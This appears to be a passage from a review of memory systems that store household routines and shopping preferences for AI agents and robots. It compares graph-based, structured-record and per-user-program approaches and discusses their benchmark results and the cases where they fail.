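Hierarchical edges connect the user to each preference, each preference to its steps, and each step to its object and location. Temporal edges put the steps in order. A preference that only identifies what a single object means to the user, such as "my favorite cup", has no steps, so it links directly to the object.

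When the user gives a new instruction, a language model updates the graph as follows:

1. It extracts the preference and the objects, places and steps that belong to it.
2. It searches for similar entries among preferences of the same type (routines or object meanings) and collects everything connected to them.
3. It decides whether the instruction adds a preference or changes an existing one.
4. To add a preference, it creates a new knowledge node. To change one, it deletes the old knowledge node and writes a replacement.
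5. It reuses an existing object or location node if the new description is similar enough, and otherwise creates another.

Retrieval also begins by extracting the preference from the request and searching for similar entries. The model then rewrites the matching part of the graph as ordinary sentences for the agent to read.

All four models in the format test did substantially better with the graph, whether a request needed one preference or two. The gains were especially large for routines. However, the agents still had their five full task records, including the right one, so the graph gave them a second statement of the preference. Some of the improvement may have come from reading the preference in plain words, which helped agents a great deal in MemPABench. Testing a simple list of the same sentences, without the graph, would have shown how much the structure contributed.

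### Changing the table and keeping the rest

Suppose the user says, "I have breakfast at the coffee table now." The graph should change like this:

| Part of the routine | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Breakfast setup | Same |
| First step | Place the cup on the kitchen table | Place the cup on the coffee table |
| Second step | Place the plate on the kitchen table, next to the cup | Place the plate on the coffee table, next to the cup |
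| Objects | Cup and plate | Same |
| Order | Cup, then plate | Same |

The system can add a location node for the coffee table and point both steps to it. But the old location also appears in the text of each step, and perhaps in the description of the routine, so the graph would contradict itself if the system changed only the links. MEMENTO's procedure has the model rewrite the whole preference, which could fix the text, but the model might leave out the plate or the detail that it goes next to the cup.

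A temporary change is harder to handle. If the user asks for breakfast "on the coffee table this time", updating the memory would erase the usual location, while adding a new one would leave two breakfast setups without showing which is usual. The agent should change the location for the current task and leave the stored routine alone, but the update procedure doesn't allow this.

The graph can also hold the user's reason, which would help an agent choose a new location. In one of the researchers' examples, the description of a play routine includes the reason a toy vehicle stays on the couch, "so it's easy to find". If the couch were gone, an agent could look for another visible spot. This works only if the user gave a reason and the model kept it.

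All of this makes the graph look well suited to MEMENTO's changed-location tasks, but Kwon and colleagues don't report how it performed on them.

In a test of what happens when users rename things, three undergraduates reworded instructions for one simulated home. The system always chose correctly whether to add or update a preference, but it missed five of 20 references to objects and places it had already stored. For example, it created separate entries for "mouse pad" and "mouse mat", and for "clock" and "alarm clock". If the user later moved the alarm clock, a routine linked to the old "clock" entry could send the robot to the wrong place.

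Another missed reference was to a location stored as "another shelf", which the user had called a "separate shelf". Merging the two entries wouldn't have helped much, because "another shelf" identifies a place only within the conversation where the user said it. Even when a graph stores a location separately from the rest of a routine, the stored description may not be enough to find it.

### Where a preference applies and whether it still holds

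Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, use text records with four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. The status shows whether a preference is active, a later one has replaced it, or the user has withdrawn it. Some invented records for breakfast might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup goes next to the plate | Breakfasts in two rooms | Wherever the user eats breakfast | Active |
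| Breakfast is at the coffee table | One request | This morning only | Active |
| The user wants cereal | Requests in March | Workdays | Replaced by toast |

An agent can use the first record to decide what to keep when breakfast moves, and the second to make a temporary change without losing the usual routine. But if it had seen only one breakfast in the kitchen, it would have to guess how broadly the preference applies.

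The records come from a small language model that rereads the user's history for each request and writes down only what is relevant. One user asked for dog food without naming a brand, flavor or size. The records listed the user's usual brand, a 1 kg bag and chicken as the current flavor, with beef as an alternative. The shop had only beef in stock, so in all four attempts the agent bought beef in the usual brand and size. This is a modest but clear example of an agent changing one part of a stored preference and keeping the rest.

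With Qwen3.5-397B as the answering model, HabitusMem scored 53.7% on PersonaMem-v2's multiple-choice questions, above the best competing memory system (48.9%) but below the full history (56.9%). On open-ended questions, it scored 0.326, against 0.227 for the full history. Lu and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice options help a model spot the relevant preference in a long history, and that open-ended questions provide no such help.

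Most of the benefit came from selecting what was relevant to the request. When the model that writes the records was not shown the request, Qwen's accuracy fell to about 40%, lower than with no memory. Training that model to write plain text, without the evidence, scope and status fields, lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.9 with the other answering model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen succeeded in all four attempts on 17.3% of shopping and booking tasks with plain text, compared with 13.1% with the full records.

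The fields matter more when the answer depends on an exception. In one set of ten questions, a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, and the user was alone. Qwen answered all ten correctly with the fields and seven with plain text, but DeepSeek got only two right even with the fields. In another ten cases, the user had withdrawn the preference. The records marked the withdrawal every time, but Qwen answered only one correctly and DeepSeek two.

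### From one kind of product to another

A memory that holds only specific choices, such as a brand of dog food, helps little when the user asks about something else. In *HYPERHARNESS*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give each user a short program written by a language model. The program searches the user's history and adds guidance for the model that answers. They test it on MemoryCD, where an agent uses someone's history with books, electronics and beauty products to make predictions about home products.

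The clearest evidence that preferences carry over to new situations comes from a task in which the model ranks products for the user. A perfect ranking would score 100.

| Answering model | No history | As much recent history as fits | Personal program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.5 | 20.0 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.3 | 24.4 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.6 | 30.1 | 35.0 |

History with other products helped all three models, and the programs helped them use it better. Across all four MemoryCD tasks, which also include predicting ratings and writing reviews, the models scored less than a point higher with the programs than with the long history.

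The combined scores are weaker evidence about taste. About two-thirds of GPT-5.6-Luna's total gain over having no history came from predicting star ratings. One of its programs predicts them partly by counting how often the reviewer gave each rating in the past. Knowing that someone usually gives four stars helps predict their next rating, but not which lamp they would choose. The models also had all three histories at once, so the results don't show which one helped. In the earlier MemoryCD results for home and kitchen products, a history with electronics helped but one with books did not.

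All the test users were new to the system. Tan and colleagues also examined whether the system's way of writing programs works for users unlike those in its training, a separate question from whether one person's preferences carry over to new products.

The same program describes its reviewer as someone who values practical usefulness, dependable performance, thoughtful design and reasonable value. This description works like a general rule that applies to a lamp as easily as to a laptop. It is much less useful for a household routine, because a robot told only that the user is practical can't infer that the cup goes next to the plate.
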